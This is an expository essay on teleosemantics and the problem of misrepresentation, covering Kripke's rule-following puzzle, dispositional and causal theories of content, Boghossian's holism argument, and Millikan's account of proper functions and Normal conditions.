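# Can selection history say when a representation is correct? Teleosemantics, Normal conditions and the circularity problem

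## The problem of error for theories of meaning

Teleosemantics is a family of theories about how thoughts, perceptions and signs come to be about things. They hold that what a mental state is about depends on its function, much as a heart has the function of pumping blood. In most versions, a history of selection determines that function. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau each published a version in 1984. Both wanted to explain meaning in terms a biologist could accept.

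Teleosemantics is interesting largely because of how it treats mistakes. People call things by the wrong names, add up bills wrongly and believe what is false. A theory of meaning has to allow for such mistakes, but several natural theories cannot.

### Representation and misrepresentation

A *representation* is a state or sign that stands for something and can be correct or incorrect. Beliefs, sentences and maps are representations. The *content* of a representation is what it is about, and this determines when it is correct. Its *correctness condition* is the state of affairs that must hold for it to be true or, if it is a word, to apply correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives two examples. The belief that the cat is on the mat is true if the cat is on the mat and false if the cat is on the roof. The word "blue" applies correctly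 to a US postbox and incorrectly to a ripe tomato. *Misrepresentation* is the occurrence of a representation when its correctness condition does not hold.

Some things that people ordinarily call meaning leave no room for misrepresentation. Smoke means fire, and certain spots mean measles. If a child with those spots turns out not to have measles, then the spots never meant measles, and somebody misread them. But a sentence can be false and keep its meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out that "Colleen currently has measles" means the same thing even when Colleen is well. Thoughts are like sentences in this respect, so an account of their content needs more than the reliable link between smoke and fire.

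A theory of content must also avoid circularity. The sign "%" means percent because people have agreed to use it that way, but thoughts can hardly get their content by agreement, since people need thoughts to agree on anything. Philosophers who want a naturalistic account therefore try to explain content without relying on the notions of meaning, belief or correctness, any of which would make the explanation circular. Likewise, anyone building a computer that genuinely thinks would have to give its internal parts their content through purely physical conditions.

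### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke gave the problem its best-known form in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), a book about Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on what it is to follow a rule. Suppose that a speaker, Jones, has never added a number as large as 57. (Everybody's past sums stop somewhere, so if 57 is too small for the example, a larger number will do.) Somebody asks her for 68 + 57 and she answers 125. A sceptic now tells her that, given what she has always meant by "+", she should have answered 5. Perhaps she never meant addition. Perhaps she meant *quaddition*, or "quus", which Kripke defines like this:

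x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

Every sum Jones has ever done fits both functions. What fact about her, then, makes it the case that she meant addition?

The sceptic agrees that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125 but questions which function Jones's sign stood for. Kripke allows Jones complete knowledge of everything she has ever done, thought or felt, so the puzzle does not depend on faulty memory. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, concludes that the puzzle concerns what meaning consists in and not how anyone knows about it, because if Jones cannot find a fact that settles what she meant even with all the facts in front of her, there is no such fact. He also argues that the puzzle applies to thoughts as well as words, since a mental state with content has a correctness condition just as a word does. The puzzle also extends well beyond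 arithmetic. Jones's past uses of "green" fit the hypothesis that she meant *grue*, a colour word that applies to green things before a certain date and to blue things after it.

If Jones replies that she learned a rule for adding, Kripke's sceptic can question what the words in the rule mean. She might have told herself that to add x and y, she should count out x marbles, count out y marbles, push the heaps together and count them all. But she has only ever counted heaps of limited size, so perhaps by "count" she meant "quount", which gives a different result from counting when the heaps are large. Any further rule she cites will consist of more words or thoughts, which the sceptic can question in the same way.

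### The simplest dispositional answer

Jones can also reply that, before anyone asked her, it was already true that she *would* have answered 125. That is a fact about a *disposition*, a tendency to respond in a certain way in certain circumstances. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and Jones can likewise be disposed to give an answer that nobody has yet asked for.

The simple dispositional theory turns this into an account of meaning. To mean addition by "+" is to be disposed to give the sum when asked for any sum, and to mean quaddition is to be disposed to give the quaddition answer. More generally, a speaker's word stands for whatever the speaker is disposed to apply it to. Guardo (2021), in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*, illustrates the theory's appeal with an invented colour word, "karatakai", which people have so far used for the colour of a certain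 ripe fruit. When they come across a shade they have never seen, their past use of the word does not determine whether the shade counts as karatakai. But they were already disposed either to call it that or not to, so the dispositional theory gives an answer. The theory also seems to respect the ban on circularity, because it mentions only circumstances and responses.

Kripke raised three objections. The first concerns finitude. Some numbers are so long that Jones would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to add them. Her dispositions therefore fit addition and a function that differs from addition only for such numbers equally well. The second concerns normativity. If Jones means addition, she *should* answer 125, but her dispositions determine only what she would answer. (Philosophers still dispute whether meaning implies an "ought" in any strong sense.) The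 third concerns error, and it applies even to small numbers and everyday words.

### How the simple theory loses the mistake

Suppose Smith always forgets to carry when she adds. Asked for 19 + 19, she adds the nines to get 18, writes down the 8 and drops the 1. Then she adds the two remaining ones, writes down 2, and gives 28 as her answer. Her error is a standing disposition rather than an occasional slip.

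The simple theory rules out the natural description of Smith, which is that she means addition by "+" and is bad at it. On this theory, she means whatever function her answers fit, and her answer for 19 + 19 is 28. Her "+" must therefore stand for addition without carrying. That function is well defined. It agrees with addition whenever no column reaches ten, as in 12 + 13, and its value for 19 and 19 is 28. The theory therefore implies that Smith answered correctly, and that the teacher who marks her answer wrong has misunderstood which function she was computing.

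The simple dispositional theory makes Smith's wrong answer correct by assigning him an unexpected function, much as Kripke's sceptic used quus to make Jones's right answer look wrong. Here, though, the reassignment follows from the theory itself. It would not help a defender to reply that Smith obviously *intends* to give the sum, because an intention to give the sum is a state with content, and content is what the theory was supposed to explain.

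Boghossian's example does the same for an ordinary noun. A speaker who means horse by "horse" is disposed to call horses "horse". On a sufficiently dark night, faced with a sufficiently horsey-looking cow, the same speaker is disposed to call the cow "horse" as well. Intuitively that second disposition is a disposition to make a mistake. But if the word stands for whatever the speaker is disposed to apply it to, the cow falls under it too, and "horse" turns out to mean *horse or cow*. (Strictly, the second half should perhaps be something like "cow that looks like a horse in the dark", which is no improvement.)

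Boghossian finds two faults in the simple theory. The shallower one is that it gives "horse" the wrong extension, that is, the wrong set of things to which the word correctly applies. An amendment to deal with bad light might correct this. The deeper fault is that the theory's definition makes it impossible for any speaker to be disposed to misapply any word. Let D be the set of things a speaker is disposed to call "horse", and let E be the word's extension. A disposition to misapply "horse" requires something that is in D but not in E, and the theory identifies E with D. Boghossian recalls Wittgenstein's remark that if whatever seems right to me is right, then talk of being right makes no sense.

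A community's dispositions can show that one speaker is wrong, but they can't reveal an error that the whole community is disposed to make. Most people do carry, so a theory that identified correct use with what the community is disposed to say could count Smith as mistaken. But if one person mistakes a cow for a horse, Boghossian asks, what is to stop 17,000 similar people from mistaking it too? Poor light and good disguises fool everyone with similar eyes in much the same way, so a whole community will share the disposition, and on the communal theory its word "horse" will mean *horse or cow* as well.

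### The disjunction problem

Causal theories of mental content also face the problem of error. On these theories, a thought is about dogs because dogs cause thoughts of that type. Dennis Stampe (1977) and Fred Dretske (1981) developed theories of this kind. Boghossian classes them as dispositional theories, since they tie the content of a mental symbol to the circumstances in which the symbol tends to occur. If he is right, this explains why they share the problem with other dispositional theories.

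Suppose a pattern of activity in someone's brain is meant to represent dogs. Dogs cause it, but so does an occasional fox seen at a distance in poor light. If the pattern means *dog*, the person is mistaken when a fox causes it, but if it means *dog or fox*, the person is right. The causal facts are the same on both interpretations. This is called the *disjunction problem*, a name that comes from Jerry Fodor's "Semantics, Wisconsin Style" (1984), because a theorist can always reinterpret a mistake as a correct representation by adding an "or" to the content.

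The problem extends slightly beyond error. A dose of LSD or a well-placed electrode might activate the dog representation, but a theory should not imply that the representation is about LSD or electrodes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* observe that someone who thinks of dogs on hearing the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" has no false belief, yet a causal theorist still has to explain why the thought is about dogs and not about the question. To solve the disjunction problem, then, a theorist must sort all the causes of a representation into those that fix its content and those that do not, of which mistakes are the most conspicuous.

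### Which dispositions count

Hardly anyone now defends the simple theory as it stands. Båve, in *Semantic Dispositionalism without Exceptions*, accepts that finitude and error refute it and proposes to ask less of the speaker. To mean prime by "prime", it ought to be enough that speakers are ready to accept something obvious and close to a definition, even if they can't tell of every number whether it is prime. Roughly, in his example, people have the concept *and* if they would immediately infer "p" from "p and q", and "p and q" from "p" and "q", whenever they considered the inference and had no reason against making it. A similar account of "+" would let Smith mean addition despite her mistakes in addition. It is less clear how far this helps with the concept *horse*. Båve suggests, briefly, that having it consists in applying it in response to certain perceptions, but a cow that looked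 enough like a horse would produce the same perceptions, so something else has to make the concept true of the horse and false of the cow.

Jackman, in *Answering Kripke's Skeptic*, argues instead that Kripke's objection works only against theories that tie the meaning of a word to particular dispositions. If meaning depends on all of a speaker's dispositions together, any one of them can conflict with the rest. Someone who calls a distant, badly lit raccoon a "cat" is mistaken because the same person would call it a "raccoon" from nearby in better light, and would deny that cats turn into raccoons when people walk up to them. This makes room for error, and what the speaker would say in the morning could explain the mistake about the cow in the same way. But the theory needs a principle for deciding which dispositions outweigh others. Some versions also begin from the sentences that a speaker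 takes to be true, and Jackman grants that taking a sentence to be true is arguably an attitude that already involves meaning.

According to Boghossian, a dispositional theorist who relies only on selected dispositions would have to find a property, M, that a disposition has if and only if it is a disposition to apply the word correctly. The theorist must also be able to describe M without mentioning meaning or content. The theory could then treat Smith's habit with the nines, and the disposition to call cows "horse" on dark nights, as the dispositions to make mistakes that they seem to be.

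Many people first suppose that M has to do with good conditions, such as daylight, sobriety and a clear head. Guardo's challenge is to justify that choice. The dispositions a speaker has when tired and drunk are as real as those she has when rested and sober, so a theory must explain why the sober ones fix the meaning. Berg (2025), in *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, notes that it is plainly circular to reply that the sober dispositions count because sober speakers get things right. Causal theorists have tried normal conditions, functions that come from natural selection, functions that come from learning, and dependencies among laws of nature, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy no proposal has won general agreement. A theory of meaning has to say which of a speaker's dispositions or past uses settle what a word means, and what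 picks them out, without appealing to the fact that they are correct.

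## Why appeals to optimal conditions tend to be circular

The property M must belong to all of a speaker's dispositions to use a word correctly and to no others. Boghossian explains that it would not be enough for every disposition with M to be correct, because a theorist who knew only that much could list things that "horse" applies to but never know whether the list was complete, and so would not know what the word means.

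According to Boghossian, the theorist must describe M in a way that gets the extension right without using semantic or intentional terms (terms for meaning, or for states that are about something, such as beliefs). The theorist must also show that having a disposition with M amounts to something that deserves to be called a correctness condition, which speakers would be inherently motivated to satisfy.

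It is easy to overlook that a dispositional theory must explain correctness as well as get extensions right. Suppose that whenever people stood on one leg, they happened to call all and only horses "horse". Their one-legged dispositions would match the word's extension, but nobody would think this explained why it is a mistake to call a cow "horse". Kripke, and Simon Blackburn after him, thought every dispositional theory would fail in this way, even if it got the extensions right. Boghossian thinks whether a theory fails depends on what M turns out to be.

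### The dilemma

Most proposals identify M with being a disposition to apply a word in *optimal conditions*, circumstances in which the speaker cannot be mistaken. If O stands for those conditions, the theorist needs the following to hold for every speaker S and every concept R:

If O obtains, then S judges that x is R only if x is R.

Boghossian considers only judgements about things the speaker perceives, where theories that appeal to optimal conditions are strongest. In his example, Neil calls horses "horse" but sometimes also calls a cow "horse" on a dark night. The theorist asks what Neil would call "horse" if the optimal conditions, O, held, in order to find out what he means by the word.

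Idealisation can be legitimate. Physicists rely on laws about ideal gases without knowing everything that would be true if such gases existed. But some idealisations are illegitimate. A tortoise does not have the ability to overtake a hare just because it would if it were much bigger and faster. So the theorist has to say what the optimal conditions O are, and this leads to a dilemma.

Defining O as the conditions in which Neil judges correctly rules out error in O, but it makes the account circular, because correct judgement is what the theorist set out to explain. The theorist can avoid the circularity by describing O in physical or psychological terms, such as noon, a distance of ten metres and a good night's sleep, but Neil could still misjudge in those conditions, because a good enough disguise would fool him.

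Dretske's (1981) theory runs into both difficulties. Dretske took the optimal conditions to be those in which a person learns a concept, when a teacher shows them only the right things. Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, replied that this ignores what the learner would have done if shown something else. Suppose a child learns "horse" from horses alone and later applies it to a cow in the dark. The child would also have called that cow "horse" if it had appeared in the dark during the lessons, so the training linked the word to horses or cows. Dretske could answer that the teacher would have corrected the child, but then the content depends on what the teacher intends to reward, and that intention itself has content.

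### The holism of belief

Boghossian argues that no choice of O avoids the dilemma, because of the way in which people form beliefs. Suppose Neil sees a currawong, an Australian bird, and takes it for a magpie. He might do this because he thinks that magpies look like that, or because he thinks that magpies are the only birds in the area. He might even believe whatever the Pope says, and believe that the Pope has called this bird a magpie. What Neil comes to believe when he sees something depends on what he believes already. Philosophers call this the *holism* of belief fixation. The argument goes like this:

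1. A dispositional theory of what Neil means by "magpie" needs conditions in which he would think "there's a magpie" only about magpies.
2. Given suitable background beliefs, almost any stimulus can cause almost any belief.
3. The conditions must therefore exclude every set of background beliefs that would lead Neil from some other thing to the thought of a magpie.
4. There seems to be no end to these sets, so the theorist cannot list them and has to exclude them by a general description.
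5. To give that description without semantic or intentional terms, the theorist would need to say, in naturalistic terms, what it is to have a belief with a certain content.
6. A theorist who could do that would already have a reductive theory of content and would not need the dispositional one.

Boghossian concludes that if a reductive theory of meaning is possible at all, it is not a dispositional theory.

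Imagining Neil without any background beliefs would not help, because he needs some of them to recognise a magpie. Cummins argues similarly in *Covariance II* that a cat will reliably cause the thought of a cat only in someone who attends properly and draws the right inferences from the right knowledge. So the theorist has to remove the misleading beliefs and keep the helpful ones. The obvious difference is that the misleading ones are false or lead to false conclusions, but the theorist isn't entitled to appeal to that difference.

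### Replies to the argument

In Weir and Miller's symposium on naturalism about content, Alexander Miller distinguishes several objections in Boghossian's argument, including one about circularity and one about open-endedness. He rejects them all and concludes that we have to judge theories of optimal conditions case by case.

There is a good case against the objection about open-endedness. In *Reconciling semantic dispositionalism with semantic holism*, Podlaskowski (2010) reports an argument by Denis McManus that every claim about what happens "other things being equal" is open-ended. A match lights when someone strikes it, other things being equal, and nobody can list everything that might prevent it. The charge of circularity is harder to answer. A chemist can describe damp and lack of oxygen without referring to a match's lighting, but the beliefs that would mislead someone are united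 by their content, which is what the theory is meant to explain.

Podlaskowski himself gives up the idea that a single disposition fixes the content of a thought. According to *conceptual role semantics*, content depends on all the ways a person uses a mental symbol, including in inferences. Someone who sees magpie droppings, for example, may be disposed to think that there are magpies about. On Boghossian's picture, this disposition is interference that the optimal conditions must exclude. Podlaskowski treats it as one of many related dispositions that together give the symbol its content, so that relations between dispositions explain how one belief affects another.

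This takes the holism of belief seriously, but it doesn't supply M. Podlaskowski still relies on "appropriate conditions" to separate mistaken uses of a symbol from correct ones, while remaining neutral about what those conditions are. Boghossian had already found this gap in conceptual role semantics. He quotes Ned Block, one of its main defenders, who asked whether a conceptual role should be ideal or reflect what people actually do, and then declined to answer.

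A theorist could also try to specify the conditions by pointing to an example. As Cummins describes it, the theorist picks an occasion on which a cat caused somebody to think of a cat. A mental symbol then means *cat* if the mechanism that operated on that occasion would produce the symbol from a cat in similar circumstances. This definition contains no semantic terms, but it leaves open which similarities matter. Cummins compares it to defining caloric, the stuff that supposedly makes things hot, as whatever increases in a pan of tap water on a lighted stove. That definition identifies caloric without explaining what it is.

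### Warren's normal situations

Jared Warren proposed a more careful dispositional theory in 2020. On this theory, Jones means addition by "+" if she is stably disposed to give the sum in the overwhelming majority of normal situations. A situation is normal if nothing interferes with her general cognitive functioning, as drunkenness, exhaustion or mind-altering chemicals would. Her answer is stable if she tends to get it again when she checks.

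The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Jones might have this disposition and yet mean some function like quaddition, in which case some of her sums would be wrong. There are infinitely many such functions, and it is hard to see how a description of normal situations could exclude them all without adding that Jones means addition. But this objection may be too hasty, because Warren identifies meaning addition with having the disposition, so on his theory a speaker who has it cannot mean anything else.

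But Warren then has to justify the claim that dispositions in normal situations settle how to use words correctly. Guardo argues that he has shown only that if they do, people are not hopelessly wrong about most of their words. The theory also looks much weaker outside arithmetic, since Neil can be sober and rested but still misinformed about magpies. Guardo adds that Warren assumes a historical account of functions. If so, the notion of a normal situation already depends on the notion of function.

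### Fodor's early theory

Fodor turned to function in 1984 because he wanted a principled way to say which conditions are normal. A voltmeter with corroded terminals may read zero when there is a voltage across them. The reading still means "no voltage", rather than "no voltage or corroded terminals", because the device is for measuring voltage. The diameter of a coin in someone's pocket varies with the temperature of the air and of the person's body, but the coin isn't for measuring anything, so there is no reason to treat one temperature as what it represents and the other as a background condition.

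Voltmeters get their purposes from people's intentions, which already have content. Fodor therefore needed purposes that exist in nature without anyone intending them, and he thought cognitive mechanisms had such purposes. On his theory, if a mechanism has the function of producing a certain mental state when, and only when, a horse is present, then that state means that a horse is present. More generally, the truth condition of a mental state is whatever causes it when cognition is working as it should, so a false belief is always a sign that something went wrong in how the person came to have it.

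It follows that beliefs formed in the right circumstances must be true. Fodor saw that this came close to verificationism, the doctrine that truth is what people would believe in the best circumstances for finding out. He also saw that he could not say the function of the cognitive mechanisms is to produce true beliefs, because "true" is a semantic term. But he thought that any reductive naturalistic theory of content would have to say that some circumstances guarantee truth, and he wrote that we should simply accept this if a workable theory requires it.

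Boghossian thinks it is implausible that optimal conditions always guarantee true judgements. An object's shape does not depend on what anyone thinks about it, so there is no reason to expect any circumstances to guarantee true judgements about shape, even if people in suitable circumstances cannot be wrong about whether they are in pain. The magpie case is also a problem for Fodor. If Neil believes a knowledgeable guide who is wrong about the currawong, his eyes, memory and reasoning may all be working as they should. Fodor can say that cognition works as it should only when it produces true beliefs, which is circular, or he can describe how it should work in biological terms and accept that Neil is mistaken even though his cognition is working properly.

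Cummins says that Fodor "briefly favored" an appeal to ideal conditions. By 1987 Fodor was defending a different account, *asymmetric dependence*. On this account, a mental symbol means *mouse* and not *mouse or shrew* if shrews cause it only because mice do, while mice would cause it even if shrews did not.

Fodor later objected to any theory on which special conditions fix content. As Podlaskowski reports the objection, many things besides magpies cause thoughts that are still about magpies. A nursery rhyme can make someone think of magpies without any failure of cognition, yet Fodor's early theory implies that only magpies cause such thoughts when cognition is working properly. Fodor also came to doubt that natural selection could distinguish finely enough between contents.

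### Function without a guarantee

Boghossian leaves room for a different use of function. He suggests that perhaps the dispositions with M are those a person would have when their cognitive mechanisms are in a certain state, and that perhaps somebody can show, without begging the question, that this is a state of proper functioning. He thinks it is conceivable that the theorist would then have "a non-circular specification" of the person's ideal responses, as opposed to the actual ones, and would thereby capture the normative force of saying what someone means. This concession concerns only whether proper functioning could provide a standard of correctness, and Boghossian goes on to argue that theories of optimal conditions get the extensions wrong.

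That argument applies only to theories on which a well-functioning system is always right. Cummins distinguishes two ways of using function in a theory of content. The first gives a whole cognitive system the function of tracking the world, and says that each of its states represents whatever it would vary with under ideal conditions. The second gives each representation its own function and derives its content from that function.

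A fuel gauge shows how a representation with its own function can be wrong although nothing is broken. If someone fills the tank with water, a gauge that works by means of a float will read "full". The float and the needle are doing exactly what they normally do, but the gauge's function is to indicate fuel, so it misrepresents what is in the tank. (The gauge gets its function from its designers, so it is only an illustration.)

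Giving each representation a function is not enough to avoid the holism argument. Dretske proposed a theory of this kind in 1986, but according to Cummins it also required that a state would vary with what it represents under optimal conditions, so the holism argument still applies. Cummins finds a real alternative in Millikan's theory. As Cummins describes it, a representation's truth condition is, roughly, a condition that figures in the explanation of how the systems that use the representation succeed in doing what selection favoured them for doing. To find that condition, a theorist asks why past uses of such representations succeeded, not what Neil would say in ideal circumstances, and so needs no list of misleading beliefs to exclude. Neil's thought about the magpie can be false even when every part of him is working as it should.

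Not everyone classifies the theories this way. Boghossian counts Papineau's theory as a theory of optimal conditions and declines to say whether Millikan's is one, while Podlaskowski cites Millikan as appealing to conditions in which a thinker cannot misapply a symbol. However a theory is classified, the holism argument applies to it if it explains what a thought is about in terms of what the thinker would judge under optimal conditions, even if the theorist describes those conditions in biological terms.

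A theory can escape the holism argument and still be wrong about content. A teleosemantic theory has to pass four tests:

1. It must specify functions and the conditions for performing them without semantic or intentional terms. As Cummins's example of the cat shows, it must also explain what representation is, and not merely avoid the forbidden words.
2. It must give representations the right extensions, so that "horse" applies to horses and not to cows in the dark, and "+" stands for addition even for numbers that nobody will ever add.
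3. It must give each representation one determinate content. Fodor pointed out in 1984 that a theorist might find naturalistic conditions for representation and then discover that several contents satisfied them equally well.
4. It must provide a real standard of correctness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* notes that people evaluate beliefs as true or false and memories as accurate or inaccurate. A teleosemanticist has to explain why failing to meet a standard set by biological function makes a belief *false*, when a heart that fails to pump blood is merely defective.

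## Proper functions and Normal conditions

Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but they are *for* pumping. Millikan calls what a thing is for its *proper function*. This is the effect of earlier items of its type that explains why selection favoured them and why such items still exist. Earlier hearts kept animals alive by pumping, and those animals had offspring with hearts. Millikan (2021) explains in *Biofunctions* that she meant "proper" in the sense of the Latin *proprius*, "one's own", and that the word expresses no approval.

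Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, offers a theoretical definition of function, like the chemist's definition of water as H2O. Critics of evolutionary accounts had objected that William Harvey discovered the function of the heart without knowing anything about natural selection. She replies that this would matter only if she were analysing the everyday concept. People also talked about water long before anyone knew its composition.

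### Two definitions

Millikan's definition has two clauses. Very roughly, an item A has F as a proper function if one of them holds:

1. Copying: A is a copy of earlier items that performed F, partly because of the features that A shares with them through copying, and A exists because they performed it.
2. Derivation: a device made A. In its circumstances that device had F as a proper function, and it normally performs F by making something like A.

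Karen Neander's definition, from 1991, covers only physiology. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, the proper function of an organism's part is to do whatever parts of that type did that added to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors and so caused natural selection to favour the genes behind the part. (Inclusive fitness takes in the offspring an organism helps its relatives to have, as well as its own.)

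The heart's noise satisfies most of the copying clause. Earlier hearts made the noise because of their valves, which present-day hearts share. It fails only the last requirement, because the noise of earlier hearts does not explain why people have hearts now. A silent pump would have kept their ancestors alive just as well. A doctor with a stethoscope occasionally saves someone's life by listening to the heart, but this has happened too rarely and too recently to explain why there are hearts. The noise fails Neander's definition for the same reason, since it added nothing to the ancestors' fitness.

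Strictly speaking, a child's heart is not a copy of a parent's heart, since a scar on a mother's heart does not appear on her child's. Parents pass on copies of genes, and Millikan's full definition, in her 1984 book, deals separately with the organs those genes build. Neander's definition mentions genes directly, while Millikan's is wider and also applies to words, customs and tools.

For the "because" in the copying clause, Millikan requires a history in which items with the trait did better than actual competitors without it, and did better because of the trait's effect. Hearts have such a history. The requirement excludes cycles like the one that produces clouds. Clouds produce rain, the rain fills rivers and seas, and water evaporates from them to form new clouds. In a sense, then, there are clouds today because earlier clouds produced rain, but rain is not what clouds are for, since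 they lack the required history.

Some things that seem to have no purpose may still satisfy the definition. Justin Garson describes Kenneth Schaffner's example of a machine that clones ball bearings. By an accident of the machine's design, smoother bearings are more likely to fall into the gaps where it copies them, so smooth bearings come to outnumber rough ones. Few people would say that the smoothness now has a function. This is a problem for a general theory of function, but less of one for a theory of content, which has to include other requirements for representation besides having a function.

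Most organs have several proper functions in a series. The heart pumps, which circulates oxygen, which keeps the brain working. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) singles out the function that is *specific* to a part, the most immediate effect it is supposed to have within the larger system. Pumping is specific to the heart. If oxygen fails to circulate, the fault may lie in the lungs while the heart is still pumping as it should.

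### How history fixes what is Normal

A *Normal explanation* explains how earlier items performed a function on the occasions that led to selection. *Normal conditions* are the circumstances that such an explanation must mention. Millikan's capital N marks the historical sense of the word. Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013), in *Millikan and Her Critics*, add that the explanation should be general and minimal, so it leaves out whatever was peculiar to one occasion or made no difference. A Normal explanation of how the heart pumps describes how its muscle contracts and its valves stop blood from flowing back. The Normal conditions include intact blood vessels and a supply of oxygen to the muscle.

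To find the Normal conditions for some function, then, a theorist looks at the past successes that contributed to selection and asks what single explanation covers most of them. Millikan (2021), in *A Bet With Peacocke*, goes through the case of honeybees. A bee that has found nectar dances in the hive, the form of the dance varies with the nectar's location, and other workers fly off in the direction that corresponds to it. Some of their ancestors may have found nectar by luck. Perhaps it lay halfway along the route, or a strong east wind blew them off course and straight to it. But in the bulk of successful flights there was nectar at the place that corresponded to the dance under one fixed rule. That is therefore a Normal condition for the workers' success, and the helpful wind is not, even if it did once feed somebody's ancestors. Moderate weather, a visible sun and a route free of bee-eaters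 are Normal conditions too. (A theory of content has to explain why the dance is about the nectar and not about the weather.)

An item can therefore produce the right result without performing its function. Papineau imagines an insect whose camouflage delights a child, and the child's laughter scares off a bird. The insect survives, but its camouflage has not performed its function of hiding the insect.

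Normal conditions need not be typical or ideal. Millikan concludes that to explain the dispositions of mice, a theorist needs the conditions in which those dispositions have actually helped mice to survive. She complains that philosophers who get into difficulties over purpose tend to appeal to "normal conditions" without saying what these are. Defining them as the conditions in which a thing works properly would be circular. They can't be the average conditions in the universe, which are those of nearly empty space close to absolute zero. Average conditions for mice are no better, because if somebody threw every mouse except one, Amos, into outer space, the disposition that Amos had "under normal conditions" would mainly be a disposition to explode. Nor can they be the best conditions, which for Amos would include a world without cats and a drug in his water that stopped his cells from ageing.

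Normal conditions can be very rare. The function of a sperm's tail is to propel it to an ovum. Hardly any sperm get there, but sperm have tails today because a few earlier ones did. Newly hatched green turtles have to run to the sea past hungry birds, and most die on the way. Millikan points out that the survivors are regularly those that happened to find a gap between the birds. An explanation of how turtles have managed to reproduce has to include those gaps.

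### Malfunction and the rival accounts

The pineal gland secretes melatonin. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joe's pineal gland is damaged and can't secrete any, but secreting melatonin is still its function. Historical theories can explain this because they hold that the gland's function depends on what earlier pineal glands did, not on what Joe's gland can do now.

Something can fail to perform its function without being damaged. A healthy sperm fails when no ovum is within reach, because a Normal condition is missing. Neil's false belief about the magpie can be a failure of this kind.

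Cummins (1975) gives the best-known alternative to historical theories in *Functional Analysis*. Scientists often explain a system's ability by breaking it down into simpler abilities of its parts. On Cummins's account, a part's function is its contribution to whichever ability of the system they are trying to explain. Philosophers call this a *causal-role function*, and it does not depend on how the part came to be there.

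Cummins deliberately left history out of his account of functions. He argued that a thing's function can explain its presence only if somebody put the thing there on purpose. Suppose a stone fragment falls from a ruined building and lodges in a mosaic, and for centuries the local people use its shadow to tell the time. Telling the time may now be its function, but the stone isn't there because it casts a shadow. Cummins thought pumping was equally irrelevant to why hearts are present.

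Millikan replies that pumping by *earlier* hearts kept some ancestors of present animals alive, so it is one of the causes of today's hearts, alongside genes and mutations. Garson thinks selection can explain why zebras in general have stripes, which deter biting flies, but doubts that it explains why any particular zebra has them. If he is right, the words "A exists because" in the copying clause are too strong. The clause is easy to repair, though, because explaining why a type of item is common is enough to separate its functions from its side effects.

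Causal-role functions can't explain why Joe's gland is defective. The gland can't secrete melatonin, so on Cummins's account secreting melatonin isn't its function, and nothing has gone wrong when it secretes none. Clouds have the causal-role function of producing rain within the water cycle, but a cloud that produces no rain is not defective. Causal-role functions also depend on which ability the investigator chooses to explain. Millikan notes that somebody could analyse a washing machine's capacity to clean clothes or its capacity to rattle the dishes in the cupboard. Functional analysis can still explain how bodies and machines work, but these problems make causal-role functions a poor foundation for a theory of misrepresentation.

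Some defenders of Cummins's approach accept that biology can do without malfunction. Others, including Christopher Boorse, say that a part functions abnormally when it does something statistically unusual. That gives the right verdict on Joe as long as most people's glands are healthy. But if pollution damaged nearly every pineal gland in the world, the damaged ones would become the statistical norm. Some real cases are similar. The typical sperm never reaches an ovum and, as Millikan observes, the typical mating display may well fail to attract a mate. A defender could take the statistics over a longer period, or only among the individuals that reproduced, but would then have to say why that period or group sets the standard. The obvious answer appeals to history, because it is that the period or group contains the cases that account for the trait's survival.

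Historical theories also face an objection from Paul Davies, who argued that they make malfunction impossible. If an item belongs to a functional type only when it has the features that selection favoured, then Joe's gland, which has lost them, is no longer a pineal gland and so can't be a malfunctioning one. Millikan's answer is to group items by where they came from, so a piece of driftwood is not an oar however closely it resembles one, and a can opener that has never opened a can is still a can opener. Sullivan-Bissett (2017), in *Malfunction defended*, thinks that historical accounts need adjusting to meet Davies's objection, and proposes two conditions on membership of a functional kind that allow its members to malfunction.

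### Old functions and new ones

An emu's wings descend from forelimbs that selection favoured for flight. The definitions so far imply that flight is still the function of those wings, so every emu's wings would be malfunctioning. To avoid this, Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed in the early 1990s that only *recent* selection determines a trait's function. The emu's lineage has been flightless for a very long time, so its wings have lost that function. Eyes keep theirs because selection continues to remove harmful mutations as they arise.

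The amendment faces a problem when a trait has not varied recently. Schwartz, in *Proper Function and Recent Selection*, argues that many traits with obvious functions may have persisted because no alternative arose, which would have left selection with no variants to act on. He proposes that a trait keeps a function it was once selected for as long as it remains useful in that way. Buller prefers a weaker historical theory that gives selection a smaller part in the definition of function.

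Millikan finds Schwartz's suggestion sensible but sees no point in drawing an exact boundary. A human infant that falls into very cold water stops breathing and goes into a kind of hibernation. Selection may well have favoured this response, perhaps in distant ancestors, though it hardly ever saves anyone now. She thinks it reasonable to say that the response has a function it seldom performs. Any theory that derives content from function will share some of this vagueness, so content will be unclear where a function is lapsing or changing.

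The derivation clause covers items too new to have been copied from anything. Suppose a chameleon settles on a surface with a pattern that no chameleon has ever met, and its skin changes to match. No earlier skin had that pattern, so the pattern has no history of selection, but the mechanism that rearranges the pigment does. The mechanism's function is to make the skin match whatever is underneath, and so hide the animal from predators. On this surface, the mechanism is supposed to produce this particular pattern, so the pattern has the *derived function* of hiding the chameleon.

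Millikan insists that a derived function is not an extra function, because the mechanism, described generally, is still doing what it has always done, which is to produce a match. Her example is a pair of identical twins, one of whom plays the violin and the other the clarinet. The violinist has calluses on the fingertips of the left hand, and the clarinettist has one on the side of the right thumb. Neither twin inherited calluses in those places, but each callus has the function of protecting the tissue beneath it, because calluses grow by a process that selection favoured for protecting skin wherever something rubs it.

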